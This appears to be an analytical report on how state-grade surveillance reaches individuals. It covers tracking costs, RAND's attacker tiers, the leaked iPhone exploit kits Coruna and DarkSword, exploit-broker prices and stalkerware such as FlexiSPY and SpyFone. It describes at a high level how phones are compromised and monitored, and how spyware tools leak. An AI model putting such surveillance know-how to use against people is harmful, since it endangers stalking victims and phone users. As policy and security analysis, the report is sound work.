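# When state-grade surveillance reaches lone individuals: past lags, forecasts and warning signs

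## What "state-grade" means and when a capability has reached one person

Surveillance is the gathering and use of information about people, usually without their agreement. For most of the twentieth century, governments were largely alone in using its most intrusive forms, because following a suspect around the clock or listening in on a network took staff, money and legal powers that few others had. A *state-grade capability* is a surveillance result that needed those resources when someone first achieved it. Companies, criminals and private individuals can now achieve some of these results, though the capabilities have spread unevenly.

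Car tracking shows how surveillance that once needed a team can come within one person's reach. In the case behind *United States v. Jones*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2012, agents attached a GPS device to the underside of a parked Jeep and recorded its movements for 28 days, to within 50 to 100 feet. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that without the device, this would have taken "a large team of agents, multiple vehicles, and perhaps aerial assistance". Apple (2026) sells the AirTag, a tag for finding keys and luggage, for $29. When the tag is out of range of its owner's phone, other people's Apple devices pick up its Bluetooth signal and report its approximate position to the owner. Apple says that the tag is for objects only, and phones warn people when an unknown tag is travelling with them. But Finklea told the US Congress in *Stalking Concerns Raised by Bluetooth Tracking Technologies*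 that a person can also put such a tracker on someone's car or among their belongings.

### Who the actors are

RAND (2024), an American research institute, quantified the differences between such actors. Its study of how to protect AI models from theft sorts hacking operations into five *operational capacity* levels, OC1 to OC5, by people, time, budget and access. The scale is still in use. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions in full, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) bases its models of cybercrime on the lowest three levels. The table compares four *actor tiers*, or classes of users ranked by resources, with RAND's levels.

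| Actor tier | Nearest RAND level | People and time | Budget for one operation | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency, top priority | OC5 | 1,000 people, years | up to $1 billion | state infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communication networks |
| Intelligence agency, standard operation | OC4 | 100 people, a year | up to $10 million | vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communication networks |
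| Government buying from a vendor | no good match | varies | varies | legal powers at home, bought technique |
| Company or criminal group | OC3 | ten experienced professionals, several months | up to $1 million | major attack infrastructure |
| (Professional hacker working alone) | OC2 | one capable professional, several weeks | up to $10,000 | personal infrastructure |
| Lone individual | OC1 or a little below | one person with limited expertise, several days | up to $1,000 | none |

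RAND's scale is a rough fit in places. Each level includes everything the levels below it can do, so no level describes a police force that has the backing of courts but buys all its hacking from a *commercial spyware vendor*, a company that sells phone-hacking tools, nominally only to governments. OC2 describes one trained person, whereas from here on a *lone individual* means someone with ordinary savings, no team, no specialist training and no official powers.

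RAND's levels have a larger gap when applied to surveillance of private persons. RAND assumes that outside attackers at the lower levels start with no access to the target, and it puts insiders at OC3, although they have far less money and skill than the criminal groups there. In private life, the attacker is usually an insider. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Office on Violence Against Women's Grant Funds Used to Address Stalking* (2022) contains a national survey in which 67% of people stalked in 2019 knew their stalker, and 25% named a current or former partner. Someone who shares a home with the target, and perhaps knows the passcode to the phone, already has access that an intelligence agency would have to work to obtain. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes replacing the single scale with separate ratings for technical skill,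 prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These would describe a patient amateur with little money better than RAND's levels do, though they don't measure closeness to the target either.

### Five parts of surveillance

Surveillance can also be divided by task. *Collection* obtains raw material such as messages, calls or pictures. *Identification* attaches a name to a face or an account. *Location* finds where someone is or was. *Analysis* turns the material into a usable description of a person's life, and *concealment* keeps that person from finding out.

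A well-run agency operation does all of this together, whereas a consumer product tends to supply one or two parts. A GPS device locates a car, for example, but gives no proof of who is driving, while an agent on foot can see that the person ahead is the right one. Private use of the parts differs too. In the Department of Justice's survey, about 874,000 victims said that a stalker had monitored them through social media. Some 610,000 reported spying with technology such as listening devices, cameras or monitoring software, and 394,000 reported tracking with a device or app. (One victim could report several of these.)

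Concealment has even become harder. The AirTag went on sale in 2021, and reports of unauthorised tracking followed, according to Help Net Security's *Apple updates AirTag with expanded range and improved findability*. On 13 May 2024 Apple and Google released alerts for unwanted trackers on both iPhones and Android phones. A buyer can still get a person's location, but has lost some of the secrecy that the team of agents routinely had.

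### Three meanings of "reach"

A capability *reaches* a lone individual when that person can get the result, which can mean three things. The capability is *demonstrated* when a researcher gets the result with means that one person could afford. It is *purchasable* when someone without skill can buy a product or service that delivers the result. It is *commonly used* when surveys, court cases or similar counts show that many people use it. A demonstration usually comes first and is the weakest evidence of what ordinary people can do, because they lack the researcher's training.

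The choice of standard can move a date by years or remove it altogether. QUANTUM was a top-secret programme of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, for packet injection, which means slipping forged data into someone's internet traffic to break into their computer. In April 2015, the security specialist Schneier reported in *The Further Democratization of QUANTUM* that Michalis Polychronakis of Stony Brook University had set a rudimentary version as homework. By the demonstrated standard, packet injection was therefore within one person's reach by 2015 at the latest, and Schneier adds that hacker tools for it existed before he first wrote about QUANTUM. The answer differs under the purchasable standard, because the only seller he names, Hacking Team, dealt with governments. He gives no count that would show whether untrained people commonly used it.

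The AirTag's launch in 2021 is too late a date for purchasable reach in location tracking, because the 394,000 tracked victims date from 2019, when people were already using cheaper or older products. Dating a capability by common use is also biased, because surveys count only the victims who noticed, so the best-concealed capabilities get the latest dates. Two researchers could agree on every fact about a technology and still differ by years on the *lag*, the time between its first known use at one tier and its reach at a lower one.

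### What tracking costs by the hour

Measuring price avoids some of these difficulties, because prices fall gradually and are recorded. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated what it would cost federal agents per hour to follow one suspect by different methods. They based their estimates on the pay and benefits of an average FBI agent, about $131,000 for 2,600 hours, or $50 an hour.

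| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $50 | $50 | $33,600 |
| Five agents on foot, covertly | $250 | $250 | $168,000 |
| One car, two agents | $105 | $105 | $70,560 |
| Five cars, covertly | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| Radio beeper and one car | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone company data, dearest on day one (AT&T) | $5.21 | $1.19 | $800 |
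| Phone company data, cheapest (Sprint) | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

The paper's arithmetic is right, except that the text puts five-car pursuit at nearly 775 times the cost of GPS, while the paper's own totals give 770. The $240 for GPS covers four hours of agents' time to fit and remove the device, plus a $40 monthly service fee. Soltani's *The Cost of Surveillance* gives a much lower ratio, 28 to 1, because it compares hourly costs over a single day. The advantage of GPS grows with time because fitting the device is a one-time cost. Secrecy accounts for much of the cost of the older methods. A lone follower risks being recognized or losing the target, so agents work in a "box" of five, which multiplies the cost of foot pursuit by five.

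Bankston and Soltani wanted a test for judges. They drew on the legal scholar Harry Surden's idea that difficulty and expense protect privacy much as a law does, so the law should step in when technology removes that protection. Under their rule, a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth or less of what the surveillance cost without it. The radio beeper, a transmitter that agents had to stay within a few miles of, cut the hourly cost of covert car pursuit from $275 to between $105 and $113, so it is not a violation under the rule. GPS is, because it costs $10 an hour or less, under a tenth of the beeper's cost. Bankston and Soltani concede that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary.

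The rule measures how much the police save, so judging the spread to individuals also requires knowing who else could pay. RAND's budgets help with this. An OC1 operation's $1,000 budget buys less than four hours of covert five-car pursuit, and OC2's $10,000 buys about a day and a half. At the same prices, $1,000 buys about twenty months of GPS tracking. The number of people needed matters at least as much as money. Someone who follows a neighbour in person draws no salary, so the cash cost may be close to nothing, but one person cannot form a five-car box or stay awake for 28 days. GPS lowered the cost and also made it possible for one person to track a car continuously without a team.

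The figures exclude the cost of equipment and of reviewing and using the data. They show that locating someone became cheap, but analyzing the data still took somebody's working hours. An *AI agent*, a model that uses tools and carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction, could reduce that labor cost. An agency's hourly rate is also a poor guide to what a newcomer would pay. RAND makes this point about hacking, where a state that has already built its tools pays far less for one more operation than it spent developing them.

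### Three accounts of how capabilities spread

On the *trickle-down* account, agencies invent and everyone else catches up. Schneier writes that secret programmes become "tomorrow's PhD theses and the next day's hacker tools", and he lists the Chinese government, criminals and individuals alongside the NSA as having had packet injection. If he is right, there should be a clear lag at each tier, and a leak from an agency or its suppliers should shorten it. The phone-hacking kits Coruna and DarkSword, which passed from government suppliers to criminals, fit this pattern. The measured lag would also tend to be too short, because a capability developed in secret becomes known only after its true starting date. RAND cites attacks that states developed years or decades before others discovered them, and national security experts told its researchers that most of the well-resourced state attacks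 they knew of had never become public.

The *shared-research* account also comes from Schneier. After reading the documents that Edward Snowden took from the NSA, he concluded in *The NSA is Not Made of Magic* (2014) that the agency's tools were the same as those used elsewhere, but better funded. He wrote that many of its implants were straightforward improvements on tools that academics and hackers had developed. On this account, the lag should be short or absent once the underlying research is public, and the tiers differ in scale, reliability and position. The exposure of a secret programme would then indicate what outsiders can probably already do.

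Schneier uses QUANTUM as an example in both essays, and the details suggest shared research. In the 2014 essay he likened it to AirPwn, a hacking tool from outside the NSA. A reader commenting on the 2015 post quoted the security firm Fox-IT, which called the NSA's method a relatively old technique that exploits a long-known weakness. Schneier thought the students' homework version would need much more work to match the NSA's. Nicholas Weaver, a computer scientist he had quoted, replied that the NSA's tool was not much more sophisticated and had the same main limitation. This evidence makes it unlikely that the NSA had a long head start in technique, though it doesn't show that the agency learned the method from hackers.

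In the *consumer-first* account, firms first build a product for the public, and governments later become customers. The $40 fee in Bankston and Soltani's GPS estimate is the price of a commercial tracking service, sold on terms much like a mobile phone contract. They also cite a survey of more than seventy police agencies in which 83% used GPS to follow suspects. FindFace, a Russian face-search website, was open to the public before the police adopted its technology. On this account, the lag from state to individual should be zero or even negative, and the signs to watch are product launches and retail prices. GPS only partly fits, because the US military built the satellites before companies built consumer devices that used them and police bought from those companies. The same history can therefore yield a lag of decades or none, depending on which step counts as the first use, which makes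 it hard to estimate how long the spread takes.

### What stays with the state

Some resources do not spread by any of these routes, because they are not techniques. The cheapest line in the cost table, four cents an hour, depends on a phone company that will hand over a customer's location. The companies in Bankston and Soltani's figures did so for law enforcement, but a private person cannot compel them at any price. In RAND's definitions, legal cover and the interception of communication infrastructure likewise appear only at OC4 and OC5. Similarly, a student can write a packet injection tool, but Schneier traced QUANTUM's strength to its "privileged position on the backbone", the main cables that carry internet traffic. According to Fox-IT, any state could mount such attacks on traffic that crosses its territory. Someone at home sees very little traffic besides their own, and encryption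 reduces even the state's advantage.

An individual may still get a similar result by other means. Spread over 28 days, a $29 tag costs about four cents an hour, the same as Sprint's rate, if one ignores the phone needed to use it and the owner's time. But the tag has to travel with the target and may set off an alert, whereas a phone company needs no access to the target. Phone companies also keep past records, so the police can ask where a phone was before anyone suspected its owner. A tracker bought today cannot provide that history. It also doesn't help with watching a whole population. Bankston and Soltani observe that the cost per person of doing so approaches zero for whoever has access to the network.

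## Phone-hacking tools: from government suppliers to criminals and public code

Whoever controls a phone can read its messages, look through its photographs and location history, and often switch on its microphone. Taking control of a phone remotely was long the work of intelligence agencies and their suppliers. In 2025 and 2026, two kits for hacking iPhones remotely, Coruna and DarkSword, passed from government customers to criminals, and someone posted a version of DarkSword on a public website.

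### What an exploit chain does

Phone makers design their systems so that one faulty app cannot take over the rest. The browser runs inside a *sandbox*, which limits what it can touch, and the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, controls access to everything else. An *exploit* is code that uses a software flaw to get past one of these barriers, and an *exploit chain* combines several exploits to take control of the device. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) describes the usual order, in which one flaw lets the attacker run code in the browser, others break out of the sandbox, and a last one takes over the kernel. The target may only have to open a web page. A *zero-click* chain needs no action from the target and can arrive, for example, in a message.

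Each exploit depends on a particular flaw in the software. A chain of exploits stops working on a phone once an update fixes any one of those flaws, unless the attacker has a substitute. A flaw with no available fix is a *zero-day*, and a flaw whose fix is published but not yet installed everywhere is an *n-day*. A chain of n-days loses targets gradually as people install the update, but still works on phones that are never updated.

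### The vendors and their customers

Many governments buy exploit chains from commercial spyware vendors, which bundle them with the spyware the chains install, the servers that run it and technical support. The best-known vendors are NSO Group, the Israeli maker of Pegasus; Intellexa, the group of companies behind Predator; and Paragon, which sells Graphite.

In *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* (Carnegie Endowment, 2023), Feldstein and Kot counted at least 74 governments that had contracted for spyware or digital forensics between 2011 and 2023. Of these, 44 were autocracies, and 56 had bought from firms based in Israel or connected to it. Forensic tools usually open a phone that the police already hold, so fewer than 74 may have bought remote hacking tools. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put the number of nations that have procured commercial intrusion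 software at around 100, up from 80 in 2023, according to SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End* (2026). A count of nations that have ever bought such software can only go up, so it shows new buyers but not how many earlier ones have stopped buying.

The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (Roberts, Herr and colleagues, 2024) identified 49 spyware vendors among 435 companies, investors and individuals connected with the trade in 42 countries. Researchers are still finding new vendors. *UltraMob* (2026), by Osservatorio Nessuno, an Italian association that studies surveillance, links iPhone and Android spyware to Robco SpA, a previously unknown Italian vendor. The spyware's operators used phishing to get Italians to install it, and the iPhone version was still on Apple's App Store when the researchers found it.

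Google's yearly review of zero-days, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (2026), counted 90 that attackers used in 2025, against 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. For the first time, Google attributed more of the year's zero-days to commercial vendors than to governments' own espionage groups. The totals cover all software and include only detected attacks.

Few contract prices are public, and Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, notes that even the industry's annual revenue is unknown. The known figures come mostly from leaks and lawsuits. *How Spy Tech Firms Let Governments See Everything on a Smartphone* (Perlroth, 2016) reported that NSO charged $500,000 for installation and $650,000 for ten iPhones, or $115,000 a phone in total. Testimony in WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO put the standard price for European governments between 2018 and 2020 at $7 million for 15 phones at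 a time. An Intellexa proposal leaked in 2022 asked €8 million for ten simultaneous infections and a hundred in total. Paragon's 2024 contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement was worth $2 million.

These sums are modest for a state. Bankston and Soltani estimate that a covert team of five agents costs $168,000 for 28 days, more than NSO charged per phone in 2016. But even that NSO package cost $1.15 million, more than the $1 million RAND allows for a criminal group's whole operation.

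### Coruna

Researchers at Google captured parts of Coruna, an iPhone hacking kit, in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company used it against selected targets. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group planted the same code on hacked Ukrainian websites and delivered it only to chosen iPhone users in one area. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on many fake finance websites, where it attacked any vulnerable iPhone that visited, wherever its owner was. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) documents all three users and lists 23 exploits, with five complete chains covering iOS 13.0 (September 2019) to iOS 17.2.1 (December 2023).

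The criminals had added code that looked for cryptocurrency wallets and bank details, and Google suspected that an AI model had written some of the code's comments. Smalley (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* that criminals used Coruna to steal cryptocurrency from more than 42,000 devices.

The kit exploited old flaws, all of which Apple had fixed by the time Google saw it in use, according to Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026). The newest chain began with a browser flaw that Apple fixed on 22 January 2024, about 13 months before Google's first sighting and nearly two years before the Chinese campaign. After Google published its findings on 3 March 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies until 26 March to fix three of the flaws, The Hacker News (2026)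 reported. Apple released updates for iOS 15 and iOS 16 on 11 March, according to Tom's Guide's *'Darksword' exploit just went global*. These protected older phones that cannot run the current system.

Who built Coruna is less certain. The comments in its code are in native English. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* reports that Rocky Cole, co-founder of the phone security company iVerify, told WIRED that Coruna took millions of dollars to develop and resembles modules that others have publicly attributed to the US government. TechCrunch reported that researchers had tied it to Trenchant, the hacking division of the US defence contractor L3Harris. Two of its exploits also use flaws that were exploited in Operation Triangulation, an iPhone hacking campaign that the security company Kaspersky uncovered in 2023, but different teams can exploit the same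 flaw.

A criminal case makes the Trenchant theory more plausible. In October 2025 Peter Williams, a former general manager of Trenchant who had earlier worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets. Between 2022 and 2025 he had taken at least eight exploits or components and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker, for $1.3 million in cryptocurrency. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026, *Inside the story of the US defense contractor who leaked hacking tools*). The US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero the same month and said the broker had resold the tools to at least one unauthorised user.

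A US supplier probably built at least part of Coruna, and Williams's sales are a plausible explanation for how it leaked. But the public evidence doesn't prove Smalley's claim that Coruna "has been directly tied" to him. The plea, sentence and sanctions all came before Google made the name Coruna public, and Google called the kit's route "unclear". The dates fit, and Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, notes that Operation Zero claims to resell to non-NATO buyers, including the Russian government. However, the first known user was a surveillance company's customer, and Coruna has 23 exploits while Williams admitted to eight items (though one "component" might contain several exploits).

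### DarkSword

Google first saw DarkSword in early November 2025, on a website that imitated Snapchat and targeted people in Saudi Arabia. Later that month it appeared in Turkey in activity associated with PARS Defense, a Turkish commercial vendor. Another of the firm's customers used it in Malaysia in January 2026. By December 2025, the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna was also using DarkSword against Ukrainians.

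The chain uses six flaws, three of them zero-days, and works on iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) dates the last fix to iOS 26.3, which Apple released in February 2026. The complete chain had already stopped working on updated phones by then, because Apple had fixed two of the flaws it needs in iOS 18.7.2 and 26.1. Both updates came out in early November 2025, at about the time Google first saw the chain.

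Google published its analysis of the DarkSword iPhone exploit on 18 March 2026. Within about a week, someone had posted a version of the exploit on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Up to a quarter of all iPhones still ran iOS 18, according to CyberScoop's *DarkSword’s GitHub leak threatens to turn elite iPhone hacking into a tool*, and Hackread's *DarkSword iPhone Exploit Leaked Online, Hundreds of Millions at Risk* put the number of exposed phones at up to 270 million. Both figures are upper limits on how many phones attackers could have hacked, not counts of actual victims.

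By August, seven or eight independent groups of hackers were already using the code, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Код взлома айфонов, случайно попавший на GitHub, уже используют семь-восемь независимых групп*. In October, researchers described a new variant that targeted cryptocurrency wallets, files, photos and notes on unpatched iPhones, according to IBTimes UK's *Unpatched iPhones Are Being Targeted by P7 DarkSword Spyware* (2026). Roshan and Stein linked more than 480 advertising domains to one criminal operation that used both the Coruna and DarkSword families between 12 May and 17 November 2026. The operation targeted people in over 47 countries. In a separate attack on 16 November, hackers used hijacked scripts on the websites of 178 organisations to deliver the same kits.

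### How the tools changed hands

Licensed sales spread a capability from the few states that can build it to those that can buy it. The vendor keeps some control because it can withhold updates and support. But every attack sends part of the exploit chain to a phone or server where someone may record it, which is how Google obtained its first pieces of Coruna.

Rivals can copy tools that are exposed in this way. In *Buckeye*, Symantec (2019) found that a Chinese espionage group had used variants of NSA tools in March 2016, a year before those tools leaked, and suggested that the group might have rebuilt them from traffic it had captured during an attack. In *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits*, Lecigne (2024) reported that a suspected Russian state group used an iPhone exploit in November 2023 with the same trigger as one Intellexa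 had used two months earlier. He could not tell how the group had got it. Reconstructing an exploit takes skilled people, so this route mostly benefits other states.

Theft and resale can skip tiers, since a thief has none of the vendor's reasons to be selective about customers and none of its costs. Williams's $1.3 million comes to about $160,000 per item, and Particle.news' *Ex-L3Harris Cyber Unit Chief Gets 87 Months for Selling Zero-Day Tools* reports an estimated loss of $35 million from the theft.

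A public leak makes hacking tools free, and the best-known precedent involved Windows computers. On 14 April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA. The agency had used one of them, EternalBlue, for more than five years, according to former officials who spoke to *The Washington Post*. Microsoft had released a fix a month before the leak. On 12 May, 28 days after the leak, the WannaCry worm used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in some 150 countries and lock their files. NotPetya, which also used EternalBlue, followed in June. The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.

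As with EternalBlue, a fix was already out when DarkSword leaked, and the damage fell on those who had not installed it. But EternalBlue could spread from one computer to the next, while DarkSword works only when a victim loads a web page. The 2017 EternalBlue case also shows that states may be the first to make heavy use of code that anyone can download.

Coruna was first seen in use by a vendor's customer, and about ten months later by criminals. DarkSword appeared on GitHub four to five months after its first known use. The true lags are longer, as with any capability developed in secret, and EternalBlue's five years of hidden use suggest how much longer.

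### What a new chain costs

Brokers buy new exploits from researchers and resell them, mostly to governments. Those that advertise their maximum payouts include Zerodium in the United States, Crowdfense and Advanced Security Solutions in the United Arab Emirates, and Operation Zero in Russia.

| Date | Broker | Top advertised payment for an iPhone chain |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Zerodium | $1 million |
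| 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5 million |
| January 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3 million |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero | $20 million |
| April 2024 | Crowdfense | $5 million to $7 million |
| August 2025 | Advanced Security Solutions | $20 million (any smartphone, by text message) |

The highest advertised prices for phone exploits have risen. Crowdfense's top prices roughly doubled in five years, and they offer the best comparison because the buyer is the same. The rise has not been steady. In May 2020, Zerodium stopped buying several types of iPhone exploit for a few months because researchers had offered it too many. Brokers also have reason to exaggerate the maximums they advertise, and few actual sales become public.

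Even the low end of Crowdfense's 2024 price range is 5,000 times RAND's budget for a lone amateur and five times its budget for a criminal group. The criminals in the Coruna and DarkSword cases used second-hand exploit chains, which cost far less.

### Has phone hacking reached individuals?

The brokers charge more than a lone individual could afford for a silent attack on an up-to-date iPhone, although the French Foreign Ministry stated in November 2026 that any actor can now buy the ability to break into a phone silently. One person can build such an attack: Ian Beer of Google's Project Zero worked alone for about six months to develop an exploit that took over nearby iPhones without any action by their owners. But Beer is among the world's leading specialists, and Apple had already fixed the flaw when he published the exploit in 2020. AI models that write exploits could reduce the expertise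 needed, but neither kit's history shows that happening yet.

The claim is stronger for phones that lack updates. Anyone has been able to download DarkSword for free since March 2026, and Matthias Frielingsdorf, another co-founder of iVerify, told TechCrunch that using the leaked files required no expertise in iOS. That supports *demonstrated* reach, with two reservations. Spying on a particular person also requires that person to have a vulnerable phone and open the right page. The known users of the leaked code are groups, some of which have advertising accounts, servers and a system for processing stolen wallets.

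There is little sign that lone individuals can buy tools to hack iPhones remotely. Smalley reports iVerify's finding that cheap, ready-made spyware kits let criminals take over Android phones from afar, but gives no prices or success rates. Consumer monitoring apps are a simpler way to read a partner's messages, and people usually install them with the phone in hand.

iVerify's scans give some idea of how common these infections are. In 2026 the company found 1.07 spyware infections per 1,000 consumer scans. Criminals using Coruna or DarkSword accounted for about three quarters of its detections, and commercial spyware such as Pegasus for the rest. At those proportions, roughly 0.8 in 1,000 scans turned up one of the two kits. The people scanned had chosen to run a free check, and iVerify sells phone protection, so the rate may not hold for the public at large. It found 2.5 Pegasus infections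 per 1,000 devices in 2024, but many of those users had reason to fear that a government was watching them. The number of consumers running the check has since quadrupled, so the two rates do not show that infections fell.

Ordinary people are also receiving warnings about government-grade spyware. *Spyware attacks trend toward hitting just about anyone* (Starks, 2026) cites iVerify's examples of a limousine driver in Australia and the children of a bus driver in Ottawa, who all received threat notifications from Apple. iVerify found no Apple notifications among the victims of Coruna and DarkSword, so these cases probably involve other spyware. They suggest that the range of targets has widened, but they aren't evidence that ordinary people have become attackers.

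The evidence indicates that state-grade phone hacking has reached criminal groups, but only for phones that are behind on updates. For lone individuals, it has reached the demonstrated stage at most, again only on outdated phones. Attackers may yet find ways into more up-to-date phones. Roshan and Stein found references to two more kits in code that the advertising criminals had left exposed, one of them meant for phones already patched against DarkSword. Key files for both kits were missing, so it is unclear whether either works.

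### Hardening, sanctions and the Pall Mall Process

Apple has made its phones harder to attack in two main ways. Lockdown Mode, an optional setting from 2022, switches off features that attackers often exploit. Memory Integrity Enforcement, which arrived with the iPhone 17 in September 2025, uses the chip to block many attacks that corrupt the phone's memory. Coruna quits when it detects Lockdown Mode, which suggests that hardening works. Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now, told CyberScoop in March 2026 that nobody had yet seen spyware infect an iPhone in Lockdown Mode. Rising broker prices also suggest that hardening works, although growing demand from governments would raise them too.

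Sanctions have a weaker record. The US put NSO on a trade blacklist in November 2021 and imposed financial sanctions on Intellexa's founder and several of its companies in March 2024. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Sanctioned but Still Spying* (2025) found that Intellexa was still acquiring and using zero-days, and in December 2025 the US lifted sanctions on three people linked to the company. The British count of buyer countries also rose by about 20 while these measures were in force. It might have risen faster without them, but no published figure shows this.

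The Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in 2024, tries to set common rules for the trade. Twenty-seven countries have signed its 2025 code of practice for governments. On 11 November 2026 it added guidelines for companies, under which vendors should vet their customers, build in technical safeguards and halt sales where serious misuse is a credible risk. Martin (2026) reported in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* that 43 countries had sent representatives but only 14 governments, including the United States, endorsed the guidelines. Ignoring them carries no penalties. In *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026), Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a US think tank, said there is no clear and coherent way to track what countries do to carry them out.

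The guidelines also mainly cover licensed sales. Vetting customers would not have stopped Williams, who stole from his own employer, or whoever put DarkSword on GitHub. Access Now and other groups had asked for mandatory kill switches, which would let a vendor disable a tool after losing control of it, but the final guidelines do not require them. Such a switch might have limited the damage from a stolen kit, at least until someone removed it from the code.

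## Stalkerware: phone monitoring sold to anyone

*Stalkerware* is phone-monitoring software that companies sell to the public and that buyers often install without the owner's consent. It relies on access to the phone and its passcode. Someone who wants to read a partner's messages often has both, so they seldom need an exploit chain. The software gives the buyer much of what a government gets from Pegasus, including messages, location and sometimes microphone audio.

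### Access in place of an exploit

The buyer usually pays on the vendor's website, installs the app on the other person's phone and later logs in to a web page to see what it has collected. The app hides itself and keeps sending data to the vendor's servers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, gave one of the fullest official descriptions of such a product when it brought a case against the maker of SpyFone, an American product. According to the FTC, SpyFone's apps secretly collected photos, text messages, web histories and location. One of them also let the buyer take pictures remotely, switch on the microphone and record calls. To install the apps, the buyer had to disable or get around many of the phone's own restrictions by hand, whereas an attacker with an exploit chain can break through a phone's defences remotely.

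The journalist Zack Whittaker has investigated these companies since 2020. In *I've investigated 'stalkerware' for five years. Here's what I've learned*, he describes the typical user as someone with physical access to a person's Android phone, or with access to the iCloud account that stores an iPhone's data online. A user who has the iCloud password may not need to handle the phone or install anything on it.

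Valites, Kim and Brumaghin, of the security research group Cisco Talos, compared FlexiSPY, a leading consumer product, with FinSpy, which the British-German company Gamma sold to governments. They found most of the capabilities comparable, though FinSpy was better at avoiding antivirus software and allowed live forensic examination of the phone from a distance. Their comparison covers what the software does after installation and leaves out remote entry, for which brokers offer millions of dollars.

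A buyer who cannot break into a phone remotely can monitor few people. Niemelä (2008), a researcher at the Finnish security company F-Secure, noted that nobody could install a new application on a locked phone. Some vendors also tied each copy to one phone's serial number, so the buyer had to handle the phone at least twice. Stalkerware is therefore of little use against a stranger, or against a former partner who has moved out and changed every password.

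A buyer who cannot get hold of the device can try to trick its owner into installing the software. In 2006, a criminal built FlexiSPY into malware for Nokia phones, the security company McAfee reported in ITWeb's *Mobile spyware blog entry* (2006). Trickery puts more people within reach, but success is less certain because the victim has to cooperate. ASPI's *Digitally watched without consent* (2026), from an Australian think tank, lists zero-click attacks among the ways spyware gets onto the phones of abused partners, but it names no consumer product that uses them.

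Stalkerware is also easier to find than government spyware. SpyFone's apps were visible in the phone's settings under the name "System Service". The makers of Catwatchful, an Android product, called it "invisible and undetectable", but SecurityWeek's *Undetectable Android Spyware Backfires, Leaks 62,000 User Logins* reports that anyone can reveal the app by dialing a certain code on an infected phone. In 2008, Niemelä could detect spy tools by putting an otherwise unused SIM card in the suspect phone, sending it some texts and checking the bill. Receiving texts should cost nothing, so charges indicated that a spy tool was forwarding them. Buyers risk exposure too, because stalkerware vendors hold their names and payment records along with the victims' data, and have often failed to protect either.

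### FlexiSPY came before Pegasus

FlexiSPY went on sale in spring 2006. On 29 March, F-Secure added it to its list of malicious software, and *First Trojan Spy for Symbian Phones* (Jarno, 2006) described a program that recorded calls and text messages and that its maker promoted for catching a cheating spouse. (Symbian ran on many Nokia phones.) McAfee's December 2006 notice put the commercial launch eight months earlier, around April. Vice's *Meet FlexiSpy, The Company Getting Rich Selling ‘Stalkerware’ to Jealous Lovers*, which draws on files a hacker stole from the company, gives the launch price as $50.

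That first version provided only texts and call records, much less than Pegasus. By February 2008, Niemelä could list products that reported a phone's GPS position, tapped its calls or turned it into a listening device by making it answer silently when a particular number called. Monitoring of text messages was therefore *purchasable* for a lone individual from 2006, and monitoring of location and sound from 2008 at the latest.

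NSO Group was founded in 2010 and made its first known sales of Pegasus around 2011. Gamma's phone spyware, FinSpy Mobile, also became public later than FlexiSPY. *You Only Click Twice* (2013), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, described a copy that someone had apparently used in Vietnam. Measured from Pegasus, the lag is about minus five years for text messages and minus three for location and sound. But agencies may have been monitoring phones in secret well before 2006, so these dates show only that the consumer product came before the best-known product sold to governments.

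FlexiSPY's origins are better evidence against the trickle-down account, in which state agencies invent surveillance tools and others catch up. Its maker, Vervata, was a small app developer in Thailand that also worked on a chat program and a barcode scanner. In 2006 a customer ordered a sample of "Monitor Software" for $1,000, and FlexiSPY appeared the same year. Nothing in the files Vice describes suggests that the company started from a state's tool.

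Later, some spyware went in the opposite direction, from the consumer trade to governments. A 2011 FlexiSPY document describes a program called Cyclops that the company was to supply for Gamma's FinSpy, with FlexiSPY specialists working in Gamma's installation team. Someone familiar with Gamma's operations confirmed to Vice that Gamma was looking for Symbian capabilities around that time. Vice still calls the relationship murky, and FlexiSPY's founder did not answer its questions. The files also mention a sister company, Raysoft, founded in 2008 for "lawful intercept sales", with regular deposits of $45,000 in 2013 and 2014. Valites and colleagues cite other leaked emails about prominent government vendors reselling ready-made software for tracking unfaithful spouses.

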